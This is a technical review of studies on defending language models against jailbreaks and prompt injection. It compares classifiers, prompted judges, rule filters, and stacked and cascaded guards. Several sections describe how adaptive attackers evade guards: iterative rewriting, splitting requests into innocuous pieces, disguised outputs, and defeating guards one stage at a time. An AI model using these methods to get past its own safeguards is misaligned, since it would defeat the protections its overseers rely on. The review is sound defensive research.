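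On injections without any added attack, the judges did much better than the classifiers. All six judges caught 95% to 98% with no false alarms, while Llama Guard 3 caught 30% and the smaller PromptGuard 2 caught 11%. Llama Guard 3's categories cover harmful content, so it wasn't built for this task. PromptGuard 2 is meant for injections as well as jailbreaks, but many injections lack the explicit jailbreak techniques it screens for.

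### A comparison that favoured small classifiers

Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) came closer to the opposite result in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*. They tested 15 defences, including several small classifiers they trained themselves. One test used held-out examples from the same collections as the training data, and another used collections the classifiers hadn't been trained on. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and detection figures.

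| Guard | Training collections: attacks caught | False alarms | Other collections: attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a small encoder | 96% | 0.4% | 91% | 2.9% |
| Random forest using single words | 62% | 0.1% | 40% | under 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73% | 0.8% | 50% | 2.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 92% | 1.9% | 94% | 5.2% |
| Prompted judge | 85% | 36% | 52% | 63% |

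DeBERTa beat Llama Guard 2 and the prompted judge in both tests. Granite Guardian, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, caught slightly more of the unfamiliar attacks than DeBERTa but flagged nearly twice as much harmless text. The small encoders needed about half a gigabyte of memory or less, compared with 26 gigabytes for Vicuna 13B, the model behind the prompted judge.

This result may not hold for current judges, partly because it used Vicuna, an old and fairly weak model, as a judge. Vicuna flagged 63% of the harmless prompts in the second test. In the 2026 study, GPT-6 Astra flagged 15% of benign requests as a judge, even though they resembled harmful ones.

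Training overlap may also have helped the classifiers. They hadn't seen the other collections, but some of those contained jailbreaks in a style that also appeared in the training data. Zizzo and colleagues removed duplicates, which prevents simple memorization, but a classifier can still benefit from having learned the style. In Young's tests, the guards that did best on public jailbreaks saw their detection rates fall by around half or more on his new prompts, which suggests how much overlap can matter.

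Zizzo and colleagues offer two readings of their results. The public collections may represent real attacks well, in which case small classifiers are good enough. Or language models may handle new attacks better, and the public collections are too narrow to show it. The second reading seems more likely given Young's results, but his 145 prompts are too few to settle it.

### More robust judges, or a friendlier test

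Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, conclude that prompted judges are more robust than other guards but much slower, especially when they reason before answering. Their table supports the claim about speed better than the claim about robustness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning took 8.6 seconds per prompt, while two small classifiers took about 0.05 seconds. They also say such judges did best on three attack sets, but small classifiers or commercial services scored higher on two of them.

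Averaged over all five attack sets, the reasoning judge had an F1 score of 0.92 and a small classifier called IAD-v3 had 0.90. The judge's lead was larger on harmless prompts that sounded harmful, with 0.81 on one set against 0.58 for IAD-v3. The classifier's strong results on attacks therefore came partly from flagging too many harmless prompts, and the judge would probably have had a clearer lead if both had been held to the same false-alarm rate.

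Another result suggests that judges can be faster. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-4o mini, averaged 0.93 on the attacks and took 0.7 seconds. Kumar and colleagues list it with the open-source guards, but it counts as a judge here because it used a prompted language model.

The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which makes IAD-v3 and a commercial guard that slightly outscored all the others on the attacks. They and their colleagues also created three of the five attack sets. On one of these, which has very long prompts, the company's commercial guard got a perfect score, while GPT-4o got 0.46. The long prompts may reveal a real weakness in judges, but an independent group should repeat the test before anyone relies on the ranking.

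### Rankings that depend on the attack

Wang and colleagues' results show how much a ranking can change within one study. Their tests included the first PromptGuard and SelfDefend, which asks a second language model to work out what the user intends. These are the shares of attacks that each let through:

| Type of attack | PromptGuard | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected from the web | 0% | 28.5% |
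| Harmful requests in Bengali | 100% | 58.4% |
| Jailbreaks refined by another language model | 94% | 18% |

A test that used only jailbreaks from the web would make PromptGuard look perfect. Such jailbreaks were probably the most common kind in its training data, and they share recognizable phrases. A Bengali request has none of those phrases, so the guard has to classify it by what the user is asking for.

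The study also ranks guards by an overall score, and PromptGuard came first even though it let through 59.7% of attacks on average. The score gives equal weight to five measures, two of which are delay and memory use, where a small classifier has an advantage. A developer with plenty of computing power would rank the same guards differently.

These comparisons include almost no rule filters. The closest thing to a keyword list is a random forest that Zizzo and colleagues trained on single words. It missed many attacks but raised almost no false alarms. None of the studies tested anything like a payee allowlist, which would have nothing to check in chat messages. The studies can therefore help a developer choose a guard for free text, but not for payments.

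### Whether a ranking survives an adaptive attacker

Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts after seeing how a guard responds, got past all four trained detectors they tested in most cases. They argue that a fixed attack set can't establish robustness, because real attackers will try things that aren't in it. They add that failing to break a guard, even after trying hard, doesn't prove that it is robust.

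A fixed set of inputs can still show that a guard is weak. Llama Guard 3's phishing results are good evidence of a problem, because an attacker could use the same approach. Jev's perfect record against forgeries on the moderation task is much weaker evidence of strength, and the phishing results show why.

The objection to replacing fixed tests altogether is that adaptive tests make guards hard to compare. Each guard faces different attacks, so its result depends partly on how well the attacker's methods suit that guard. Researchers can give the attacker the same budget against every guard, but they still have to choose the attack methods.

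Li, Huang and colleagues tried this with Jev and GPT-6 Astra. For each judge, they took the 50 blocked requests closest to the threshold and gave a program up to eight tries at changing each one, keeping the changes that brought it closer to passing. The program got 5 of the 50 past Jev and 11 past Astra. If the two judges were equally resistant, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in six, so the difference could easily be chance.

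When the program could see only the judge's decisions, not its probabilities, it succeeded 4 times in 50 against Jev and 14 times in 50 against Astra. That gap is less likely to be due to chance. Jev also did better in the adaptive tests on phishing, where the program succeeded 6 or 7 times in 50 against Jev and 13 to 20 times against Astra. However, the program chose mostly from changes that had already worked on language models, which favours Jev. Some of Astra's failures may also have occurred because it sometimes changes its decision on identical text.

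Even if Jev's advantage is real, it is little evidence about the three kinds of guard in general, because the adaptive tests covered one typed judge and one language model, with no trained classifier or rule filter.

Wang and colleagues' study covers more guards. Against one attack that adapted over several turns of conversation, every guard except GradientCuff let through at least 91% of the attempts. GradientCuff let through 71%, but it needs access to the main model's internal calculations, which many developers don't have. Guards that had performed very differently on jailbreaks from the web performed almost the same here, so the earlier ranking wouldn't have helped in choosing between them.

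### Two contests with human attackers

People can be more inventive attackers than a program that applies a short list of changes, and two projects collected human attacks on a large scale. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest with 163 registered teams. Teams submitted 72 defences, and the organizers accepted 44 after checking that they left the model useful. Attackers held 137,063 chats, about 3,100 per defence, and 35 teams broke at least one defence.

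The defences included prompts, simple rules and more complex filters. The overall counts combine them all, so they don't show whether filters written in code held up better than those that used a model, or how much a defence gained from using both. The organizers conclude that defences against prompt injection are brittle and that adaptive attacks are important for evaluating them.

*Gandalf the Red* (2025) is based on a game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. An attack counts as successful if the player gets the password, regardless of apparent intent, so no one has to judge whether an answer was harmful enough. The paper also measures how defences affect ordinary users. It reports that developers can better balance security and usefulness by limiting what the application does, combining several defences or using adaptive defences. This finding doesn't rank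 code filters against model filters.

### What an attacker's effort is worth

A guard that an attacker can eventually break may still be worth having. Suppose it takes an hour of attempts to get the shop's assistant to promise a £30 refund. Few customers would bother, so the shop might not need a better guard. An agent that can transfer £50,000 needs much more protection, because an attacker could spend weeks breaking its guard and still profit.

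Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that detectors are easy to deploy and useful for stopping some unsophisticated attacks. But they deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their results therefore don't refute the claim that guards make attacks take more effort. To test that claim, researchers would have to measure the effort needed for each success, perhaps in hours of red-teaming or number of attempts.

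The adaptive tests on Jev are a rough example of such a measurement. Hiding Jev's probabilities barely changed how many attacks succeeded, but it raised the median number of tries in a successful attack from four to six. Testing all 50 requests took about 200 seconds and cost $0.05, or about 40 seconds and one cent per success. The same test against GPT-6 Astra took about 1,600 seconds, or about two and a half minutes per success. Jev's speed helps its users, but it also lets attackers try more variations in the same time.

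Breaking either judge costs too little to deter a determined attacker. A developer could probably raise that cost more by limiting repeated attempts, for example by suspending accounts after several blocked requests. Even then, the protection lasts only until someone shares a working attack, which others can copy for almost nothing.

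## Whether stacked guards multiply their protection

A shared attack works against every application that relies on the same guard, but a second guard of a different kind might still stop it. A false note saying that staff have approved a refund may sway a model judge but has no effect on a regular expression. The regular expression misses "Consider the charge reversed", which a judge can recognize as a refund. If each guard misses one attack in ten, the two together miss one in a hundred only if their misses are independent.

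Stacked guards multiply their protection only if they miss different attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that stacking is standard advice in the literature, but that nobody had measured this condition for any pair of safeguards. "Multiplying protection" can mean that few of a given set of attacks get past both guards, or that an attacker has to do far more work to find one that does, and either can be true without the other.

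### Two guards on the same attacks

Suppose guard A lets through 20% of attacks and guard B lets through 10%. The application uses them as a veto, so an attack must pass both. If p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, the share of attacks that pass both guards is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The Greek letter φ (phi) stands for the correlation between the guards' misses. It is zero if the misses are unrelated, positive if the guards tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. With these pass rates, the square root equals 0.12, and 1,000 attacks could turn out in any of these ways:

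| How the misses overlap | φ | Attacks that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint: no attack passes both | −0.17 | 0 |
| Independent: B misses a tenth of what A misses | 0 | 20 |
| Nested: A misses everything that B misses | 0.67 | 100 |

In the nested case, guard A adds nothing, because guard B alone would also let through 100 attacks. φ can't go above 0.67 here because the guards have different pass rates, and it reaches 1 only when both miss exactly the same attacks. A moderate φ can therefore mean that one guard is redundant.

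Correlation matters more when the guards are good. If each guard lets through 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, 100 attacks in a million pass both. If their misses are correlated with a φ of only 0.16, about 1,700 pass both, which is 17 times the number found by multiplying the pass rates. The second guard still helps, since either guard alone would let through 10,000.

### Why separately built guards fail together

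Engineers who build redundant systems, such as two programs that compute the same safety-critical result, have the same problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that Littlewood, Popov and Strigini showed in 2001 that the reliability of such a system depends on how often its parts fail together, not just on how reliable each part is. Littlewood and Strigini extended the argument to security in 2004.

Guards can fail together even if their developers never share data or ideas, because some attacks are harder to recognize than others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attacks are easy and 100 are hard. Each guard misses 10 of the easy ones and 90 of the hard ones, so each has a pass rate of 10%. If the guards' misses are independent among attacks of equal difficulty, about 81 hard attacks and almost no easy ones get past both guards, compared with the 10 attacks in total that multiplying the pass rates would predict.

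This example assumes that the same attacks are hard for both guards. If the attacks that are hard for one are easy for the other, the two together could miss fewer attacks than independence predicts. This is the best reason to combine different kinds of guard. If a keyword list misses a reworded promise, a second keyword list will probably miss it too, but a model judge may catch it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the comparison with engineering fails when someone is attacking the system. The reliability models assume that demands on a system follow a fixed pattern, even if it is unknown. But an attacker can look for weaknesses the guards share and send only inputs that exploit them, which makes the guards' failures more correlated.

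### What a second guard adds to an attacker's work

A lock with three dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has 1,000 combinations. If the lock gives no sign until all three digits are right, a thief may need 1,000 tries. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief can solve the dials one at a time in at most 30 tries.

Stacked guards multiply an attacker's work only if the attacker can't defeat them one at a time. An attacker who can learn which guard blocked an attempt, or who has a copy of one of the guards, may be able to defeat them separately, in which case the work adds up instead of multiplying. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 study by McKenzie and colleagues in which staged attacks defeated a pipeline of safeguards one stage at a time.

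The correlation between guards on a fixed attack set doesn't show whether an attacker can defeat them one at a time. Two guards with completely independent misses could still reveal which of them blocked an attack, which would let the attacker work on each separately. A developer can make this harder by returning the same refusal whichever guard blocked the attack. It also helps if a change that gets an attack past one guard makes it more obvious to the other, because the attacker then has to get past both at once.

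### A classifier and a judge on recorded attacks

Chennabasappa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo provide enough figures to estimate φ for two different kinds of guard. They ran PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck separately and then together:

| Guards | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| PromptGuard 2 (trained classifier) | 7.53% | 47.01% |
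| AlignmentCheck (model judge) | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

Of the attacks that worked without a guard, the classifier let through 42.7% and the judge 16.4%. If their misses were independent, 7.0% of those attacks would pass both, and the attack success rate with both guards would be 1.23%. The measured rate was 1.75%, which gives a correlation between their misses (φ) of about 0.16. The classifier stopped 57% of the working attacks, but only 39% of those the judge missed.

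Adding the classifier to the judge was still useful, because it prevented two in five of the remaining attacks and reduced the share of completed tasks by only 0.41 percentage points. The low correlation makes sense, because the classifier scanned messages from users and tools, while the judge scanned only the agent's own messages.

But the test conditions were favourable. Chennabasappa and colleagues replayed recorded runs, so no attacker could respond to either guard. All the attacks were of one type, which the researchers describe as narrow. They expect the classifier alone to leave gaps against more varied attacks, and a classifier that misses more attacks can add less to a judge. They also counted an attack as prevented if either guard raised an alarm at any point in the run, possibly after the harm was done.

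### Layers that cover different routes

Stacked guards can protect better than they would if their failures were independent, provided each layer catches attacks that another misses. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) describe three layers for a chatbot that retrieves documents before it answers in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*. One screens the user's message with rules and a trained classifier. Another labels retrieved text so that it can't override the operator's instructions. The last checks the reply with rules and a measure of how far its meaning has drifted.

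With all three layers in place, attack success across three main models fell from 71.4% to 11.3%. Alone, the layers reduced it by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points. If each layer had stopped the same share of attacks in the stack as it did alone, about 17.3% of attacks would have succeeded, so the stack did better than it would have if the layers had worked independently.

The likely reason is that the attacks arrived by two routes. A guard on the user's message can't stop an instruction hidden in a retrieved document, but the other layers can. The screen on the user's message also passed anything it flagged to the check on the reply, and a layer tested alone didn't have that information.

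The figures from Ahmed and colleagues don't support their claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual ones. The separate reductions add up to 79.6 points, but the combined reduction was 60.1. The comparison with the reduction expected from independent guards is also rough, because it uses averages over several models and types of attack. The framework has no prompted judge, so the results don't show what one would add to rules and a classifier.

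### The catch in "at least one filter"

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten jailbreak techniques against six filters and found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. This seems to strongly support stacking, since a system that blocks whatever any of the filters flags should stop nearly all of the attacks.

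But if any filter can block a prompt, the stack also produces every filter's false alarms. The researchers paired 417 harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topics, such as a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved. PromptGuard flagged 100% of the harmless prompts. It detected nearly every jailbreak because it flagged nearly everything, so a stack that included it would be unusable.

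Without PromptGuard, the five remaining filters had false-alarm rates of 5%, 6%, 6%, 12% and 14%. A stack that blocked every prompt flagged by at least one of them would block 14% of the harmless prompts if their false alarms overlapped completely, and 43% if they didn't overlap at all. Xin and colleagues scored the filters one at a time, so they didn't measure where in that range a real stack would fall.

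A single filter would provide most of the benefit. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model used as a judge, checked both the prompts and the replies, and no more than 9% of the prompts from any technique got past it, whichever main model they targeted. But it was also the filter with the 14% false-alarm rate, which a developer relying on o3 alone would have to accept.

The same tests show what happens when a developer uses one filter twice. The researchers ran most of the filters on the input and again on the output, and reported how many attacks passed both checks. One technique, in which another language model refines the jailbreak, worked on an unprotected Mistral-7B 98% of the time:

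| Filter | Passed input check | Passed output check | Passed both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 29% | 66% | 28% | 19% |
| Llama Guard | 13% | 31% | 8% | 4% |

OpenAI's output check caught about a third of these attacks, but its input check had already caught nearly all of those. The second check helped Llama Guard more, though about twice as many attacks passed both checks as would have if the misses had been independent.

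Xin and colleagues also tried an attacker that took the filter's verdicts into account. It succeeded 88.3% of the time against OpenAI's filter, compared with 28.4% for the version that ignored the filter and 97.6% with no filter. The average number of rounds per attack rose from 2.0 to 3.4. If each guard in a stack added only one or two more rounds, the extra work would be a small obstacle for an automated attacker.

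### Three questions about one stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed's own experiment is the most detailed study of whether safeguards fail together. They argue that researchers have confused three quantities:

- *Shared vulnerability* asks whether an attacker can get the same forbidden requests past each safeguard, using a prompt tailored to each one.
- *Co-failure* asks whether two safeguards let through the same prompt. This is the overlap that φ measures in the formula.
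- *The stack's residual* asks how often an attacker succeeds when attacking the whole stack.

Two guards can both be vulnerable without failing on the same prompt. An attacker might get the same forbidden answer past a filter for odd-looking text with one prompt and past a trained classifier with another, even though each guard would have blocked the prompt that beat the other. The rate at which both guards fail on a shared set of test prompts also doesn't determine how often attacks will get past the pair, because an attacker can search for prompts outside that set.

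The experiment used seven safeguards to protect Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training. Five inspect the prompt or the model's response: a filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability, a simple statistic on unusual tokens, an 8-billion-parameter guard classifier, and two probes that read Vicuna's internal activations. The other two change how the model produces its answer, so they aren't strictly guards. One is a system prompt that encourages refusal. The other, the aggregator, runs the model on several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer from the majority.

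The researchers used 100 harmful requests, first unaltered, then with one fixed string of unusual text added, and finally in fluent prompts from an automated search that knew which safeguard it faced. These are the shares that each guard blocked:

| Guard | Plain requests | Fixed string added | Fluent, adaptive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Unusual-token statistic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
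| Guard classifier | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Probe, middle layer | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Probe, early layer | 21% | 0% | 0% |

The adaptive search got past both the improbable-text filter and the middle-layer probe every time. The filter blocked every prompt with the fixed string but no fluent prompts, and the probe blocked most of the plain requests, so the two would look like a good combination from the first two columns alone.

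### Separating shared weaknesses from easy requests

Some forbidden requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguard is in place. Two safeguards can therefore seem to share a weakness when the attack has only succeeded against both on the same easy requests.

To control for this, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the adaptive search three times against the unprotected model, with different random seeds. The runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.620. Because this correlation arose without any safeguards, the correlation between two safeguards is evidence of a shared weakness only if it is higher than 0.620.

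No pair of safeguards clearly shared blind spots. Among the fifteen pairs that excluded the guard classifier, the correlations between failures ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, and the highest was only 0.026 above the control. Without the control, these correlations would have looked like strong evidence of shared blind spots. The failures were far from independent, but most of the dependence came from the requests, since adjusting for how easily each request worked on the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation.

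Pairs that included the guard classifier had correlations of 0.110 or less. These low values are weak evidence that the classifier combines well with other guards, because it blocked almost everything and left too few misses to compare. The method therefore works best on weak guards and is least informative about the strong ones developers would want to use.

Co-failure on shared prompts was similarly misleading. The researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts from all the searches. The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, which is the only reason their φ was 1.000, a value that suggests perfect overlap. The guard classifier blocked 786.

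A guard can also have a high block rate and add little protection. When the researchers repeated the test with Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but prevented almost no successful attacks, because the model would have refused nearly all of those prompts anyway.

### Attacking the whole stack

The researchers then ran the search against whole stacks. They compared each result with a prediction from the separate runs, the number of requests on which the attack had beaten every guard in the stack.

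| Stack | Predicted attack success | Measured | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard classifier | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Filter and token statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and system prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token statistic and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

None of the four pairs performed better than its stronger member alone. The six-member stack did outperform its strongest member, but its gain was 7.4 points, compared with the 17.4 predicted from the separate runs. In the seven-member stack, the guard classifier provided almost all the protection, and the difference between the stack and the classifier alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

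Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions among the safeguards. Chance in the attack may better explain the gap for pairs of safeguards. A request that happens to work in one run may fail in another, so requiring success in two runs lowers the prediction even if the safeguards do nothing. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests against the unprotected model. With a correlation of 0.620 between runs, the formula implies that two unprotected runs would both succeed on about 67% of requests. The predictions for the pairs were 59% to 67%.

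For example, neither the filter nor the token statistic blocked any of the fluent prompts, so stacking them should have had no effect. The measured success rate was 72%, close to the unprotected 74%. The predicted rate of 65% implied protection that neither safeguard provided. Whichever explanation is right, combining separate test results made the stacks look stronger than they were.

The six-member stack had a similar result on Llama 2. The expected attack success rate, based on the separate runs, was 1.3%, but the measured rate was 6.3%, slightly worse than the best member's 5.3% on its own. The full stack of seven stopped all 300 attempts, but the guard classifier alone reduced the rate to 1.3%.

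### When the attacker changes

The researchers tested the safeguards against an automated search and then against a language model that rewrites its own prompts, which tried about a thirtieth as many candidates. The guard classifier looked like the only safeguard worth keeping after the first test, but the second test changed that conclusion.

| Protection on Vicuna-7B | Success of automated search | Success of rewriting model |
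|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

The rewriting model was much weaker than the search against the unprotected model, as its smaller budget would suggest, but it got past the guard classifier over six times as often. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of its attempts failed against the classifier. But 78% failed with no protection at all, so the classifier added little protection against this attack.

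The system prompt did the reverse, reducing the rewriting model's success by about two thirds but doing nothing against the search. Alotaibi and Ahmed don't make this argument, but their results suggest that a developer who doesn't know which attacker to expect could stack both safeguards so that each covers the other's weakness. However, they didn't attack that pair on its own, and an attacker with both methods could look for prompts that beat the two together.

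### Refusing harmless requests

Combining the system prompt with another guard would also lead to many refusals of harmless requests. On 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones, the model refused 39% with the system prompt, 26% with the guard classifier and 8% with no protection.

When each of the seven safeguards was tested alone, 60% of the harmless requests were refused in at least one test. The full stack refused all of those requests and 23 more, for a total of 83%. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests chosen to provoke mistaken refusals, the stack refused all but two.

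The extra refusals probably came from the two safeguards that change how the model answers. The model might answer a request with either safeguard alone but refuse it with both. Guards that only return a verdict on fixed text don't affect each other this way. If each guard's verdicts are consistent, a veto wrongly blocks exactly the harmless inputs that at least one guard flags.

Correlation between guards is an advantage on harmless requests, because guards that refuse the same ones block fewer in total. Of the harmless requests, 60% were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards. If the safeguards had refused independently, the figure would have been 81%. A developer therefore wants guards that catch different attacks but refuse the same harmless requests. However, a guard chosen because it catches different attacks may well refuse different harmless requests too.

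These results come from single-message jailbreaks, with no prompt injections, against two 7-billion-parameter models released in 2023. They show how a calculation of combined protection can go wrong. Because the stack contained no keyword rule or prompted judge, they don't measure how much combining a rule filter, a trained classifier and a judge would improve protection.

### Tests that include all three kinds

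A few systems combine all three. *Palisade* (2024) runs rules, a small trained classifier and a language model, and blocks a prompt if any of them flags it. It reports exceptionally few missed attacks. This is partly a result of the design, since a system that blocks on any one flag can't miss more attacks than its best component. For the same reason, it raises at least as many false alarms as the component that raises the most.

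*MCP-Guard* (2025) uses a cascade that sends only the classifier's ambiguous cases to the language model. Alarms from its rules were correct 97.7% of the time, but the rules alone caught 38.9% of attacks, so the later stages have to find most of the attacks.

Rules that rarely raise false alarms can be worth adding even if they catch few attacks. In *CAITLYN* (2026), pattern rules caught between 3.2% and 48.4% of attacks, depending on the attack set, with no false alarms. The same tests suggest that continually adding separate detectors is a poor strategy. An ensemble of separate detectors flagged 6.8% of harmless inputs. Merging them into two calls reduced this to 3.2%, while detection stayed within 2.2 percentage points of the ensemble's.

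Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) provide the most detailed records in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, an audit of their own system, CASCADE. CASCADE combines rules with a measure of how closely a text resembles known examples, and it can send uncertain cases to a local Llama 3 model for review. The similarity measure fills the role of a trained classifier, although the developers didn't train it on labelled attacks in the usual way.

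The researchers ran a separate rule engine and the pipeline on the same 3,479 attacks and 1,521 harmless texts. They also reported how many verdicts changed between the two, which is enough to work out what giving each a veto would have done. The figures count a text as flagged if the system refused it or referred it to a person.

| Guard | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine alone | 1,355 (38.9%) | 92 (6.0%) |
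| Pipeline alone | 182 (5.2%) | 178 (11.7%) |
| Both as a veto (calculated) | 132 (3.8%) | 235 (15.5%) |

If the misses had been independent, both guards would have missed only 71 attacks. The φ is about 0.16, the same as for Meta's classifier and judge, but this is probably a coincidence because the guards and attacks are so different. Adding the rule engine would catch 50 more attacks and flag 57 more harmless texts. That would be a bad trade in an application where harmless texts far outnumber attacks.

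The language model reviewed only the cases that the rest of the pipeline found uncertain. It turned 1,492 referrals into refusals, 1,443 of them correctly, which would save human reviewers a lot of work. It caught none of the 182 attacks that the pipeline missed, because the pipeline had already allowed them without sending them for review. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a judge would do on the attacks that rules and similarity miss.

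Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş acknowledge other problems. They had no separate test data, so they tested CASCADE on a collection its developers had already used to tune it. Nearly two thirds of the texts use one of five fixed templates, and the template alone reveals whether a text is an attack. The rules inside the pipeline also differed from the rule engine tested alone. By themselves, the internal rules would have flagged 52.7% of the harmless texts, but the later stages cleared most of those false alarms. These stages did more to correct the rules' false alarms than to catch attacks the rules missed. If the rules had held a veto, the later stages could not have made those corrections.

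## What stacking costs, and how the order of guards changes the result

A developer who stacks two guards has to decide what happens when only one of them flags a request. Under a veto, either guard can block a request alone, so an attack must get past both, but a mistake by either one can block a harmless request. In a cascade, the second guard checks only what the first has flagged, and a request is blocked only if both flag it. This blocks fewer harmless requests, but an attack needs to get past only one guard.

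### The same two guards in both arrangements

Suppose guard A misses 20% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless requests. Guard B misses 10% and flags 2%, but costs ten times as much to run. The application receives 1,000 attacks and 100,000 harmless requests. Both arrangements run A first, and the veto skips B if A has blocked the request. "Full overlap" means A misses every attack that B misses and flags every harmless request that B flags.

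| Arrangement | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Average cost (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 200 | 5,000 | 1.0 |
| B alone | 100 | 2,000 | 10.0 |
| Veto, independent errors | 20 | 6,900 | 10.4 |
| Veto, full overlap | 100 | 5,000 | 10.4 |
| Cascade, independent errors | 280 | 100 | 1.6 |
| Cascade, full overlap | 200 | 2,000 | 1.6 |

If the guards' errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of attacks get past the veto, and 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% get past the cascade. The veto blocks 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9% of harmless requests, and the cascade blocks 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%. The cascade takes little compute because B runs only on the 5,800 requests that A flags.

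Overlap between the guards' errors also affects the two arrangements in opposite ways. Missing the same attacks makes the veto worse and the cascade better. Flagging the same harmless requests improves the veto but removes most of the cascade's advantage. The first guard in a cascade should therefore flag every attack that the second would recognize.

Swapping the guards wouldn't change which requests either arrangement blocks, but a cascade that ran B first would use about 10 units per request instead of 1.6. The veto also causes more delay than the cascade, because nearly every user waits for B, even if both guards run at the same time. In the cascade, 94% of requests wait only for A.

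*Agentic Security* (2026) gives a similar calculation for sorting reports of security flaws when 5% of the reports are real. Adding a second judge raises the share of alarms that are correct from 14% to 57%, but lowers the share of real flaws caught from 90% to 76.5%. If both judges use the same model family with different prompts, they tend to make the same mistakes, and the increase in the share of correct alarms can disappear.

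### Why the first guard should flag too much

In the invented cascade, A causes most of the missed attacks, and B can't correct them because it never receives them. The developer can fix this by lowering A's threshold. Suppose A now misses only 2% of attacks but flags 20% of harmless requests.

With independent errors, the cascade misses 118 attacks, blocks 400 harmless requests and costs 3.1 units per request. It catches nearly as many attacks as B alone, for less than a third of the cost. Under a veto, the same change to A would block 21,600 harmless requests. A false alarm at the first stage of a cascade usually leads to only one extra check, so the first guard can flag far more requests than would be acceptable if it made the final decision.

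The cascade still can't catch an attack that B would miss. It also costs more than B alone once A flags more than nine requests in ten, and an attacker might try to cause this by sending many suspicious-looking requests. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) warns that cascades may lose their savings when the cheap component that routes requests is attacked. An attacker might instead try to keep attacks from reaching the second stage. *False Floors* (2026) considers this for systems that choose between a cheap main model and a more expensive one. If an attacker could steer every attack to the cheap model, none would be escalated, but the paper assumes this ability and doesn't demonstrate it.

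### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic applied these ideas in the successor to its 2025 classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions and the results of paying people to attack each one. The attackers had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

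| Version | Computing, relative to the first | Serious failures | Queries by attackers | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two such classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

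Attackers could get past the first version's input classifier by spreading a request across harmless-looking pieces, and past its output classifier by having the model disguise its answer so that it couldn't be interpreted without the question. A third guard of the same sort might not have fixed this weakness. Such attacks can make the model much less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with another. Cunningham and colleagues think attackers could probably find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

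The second version replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt, then checks the reply together with the prompt as the model writes it. Serious failures per query fell by about half. Four attacks on the first version had got answers to all eight questions, taking an average of 27 hours by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

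Despite the many queries, the comparison is not decisive because there were so few failures. If the two versions were equally robust, and each query were equally likely to succeed, the second would do at least this well about one time in four. Pooling the three versions that read the whole exchange gives better evidence. They had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, a result that chance would produce about one time in twenty. But the later versions also used newer classifiers and protected different models, and the attackers' questions and rewards changed.

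### Where the first cascade's saving came from

The third version screened all traffic with a small classifier and sent about 10% of it to a larger one. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage takes 0.33 and the second takes 0.10. The first stage therefore accounts for 0.33 ÷ 0.43, or about 77% of the total, which matches the published share.

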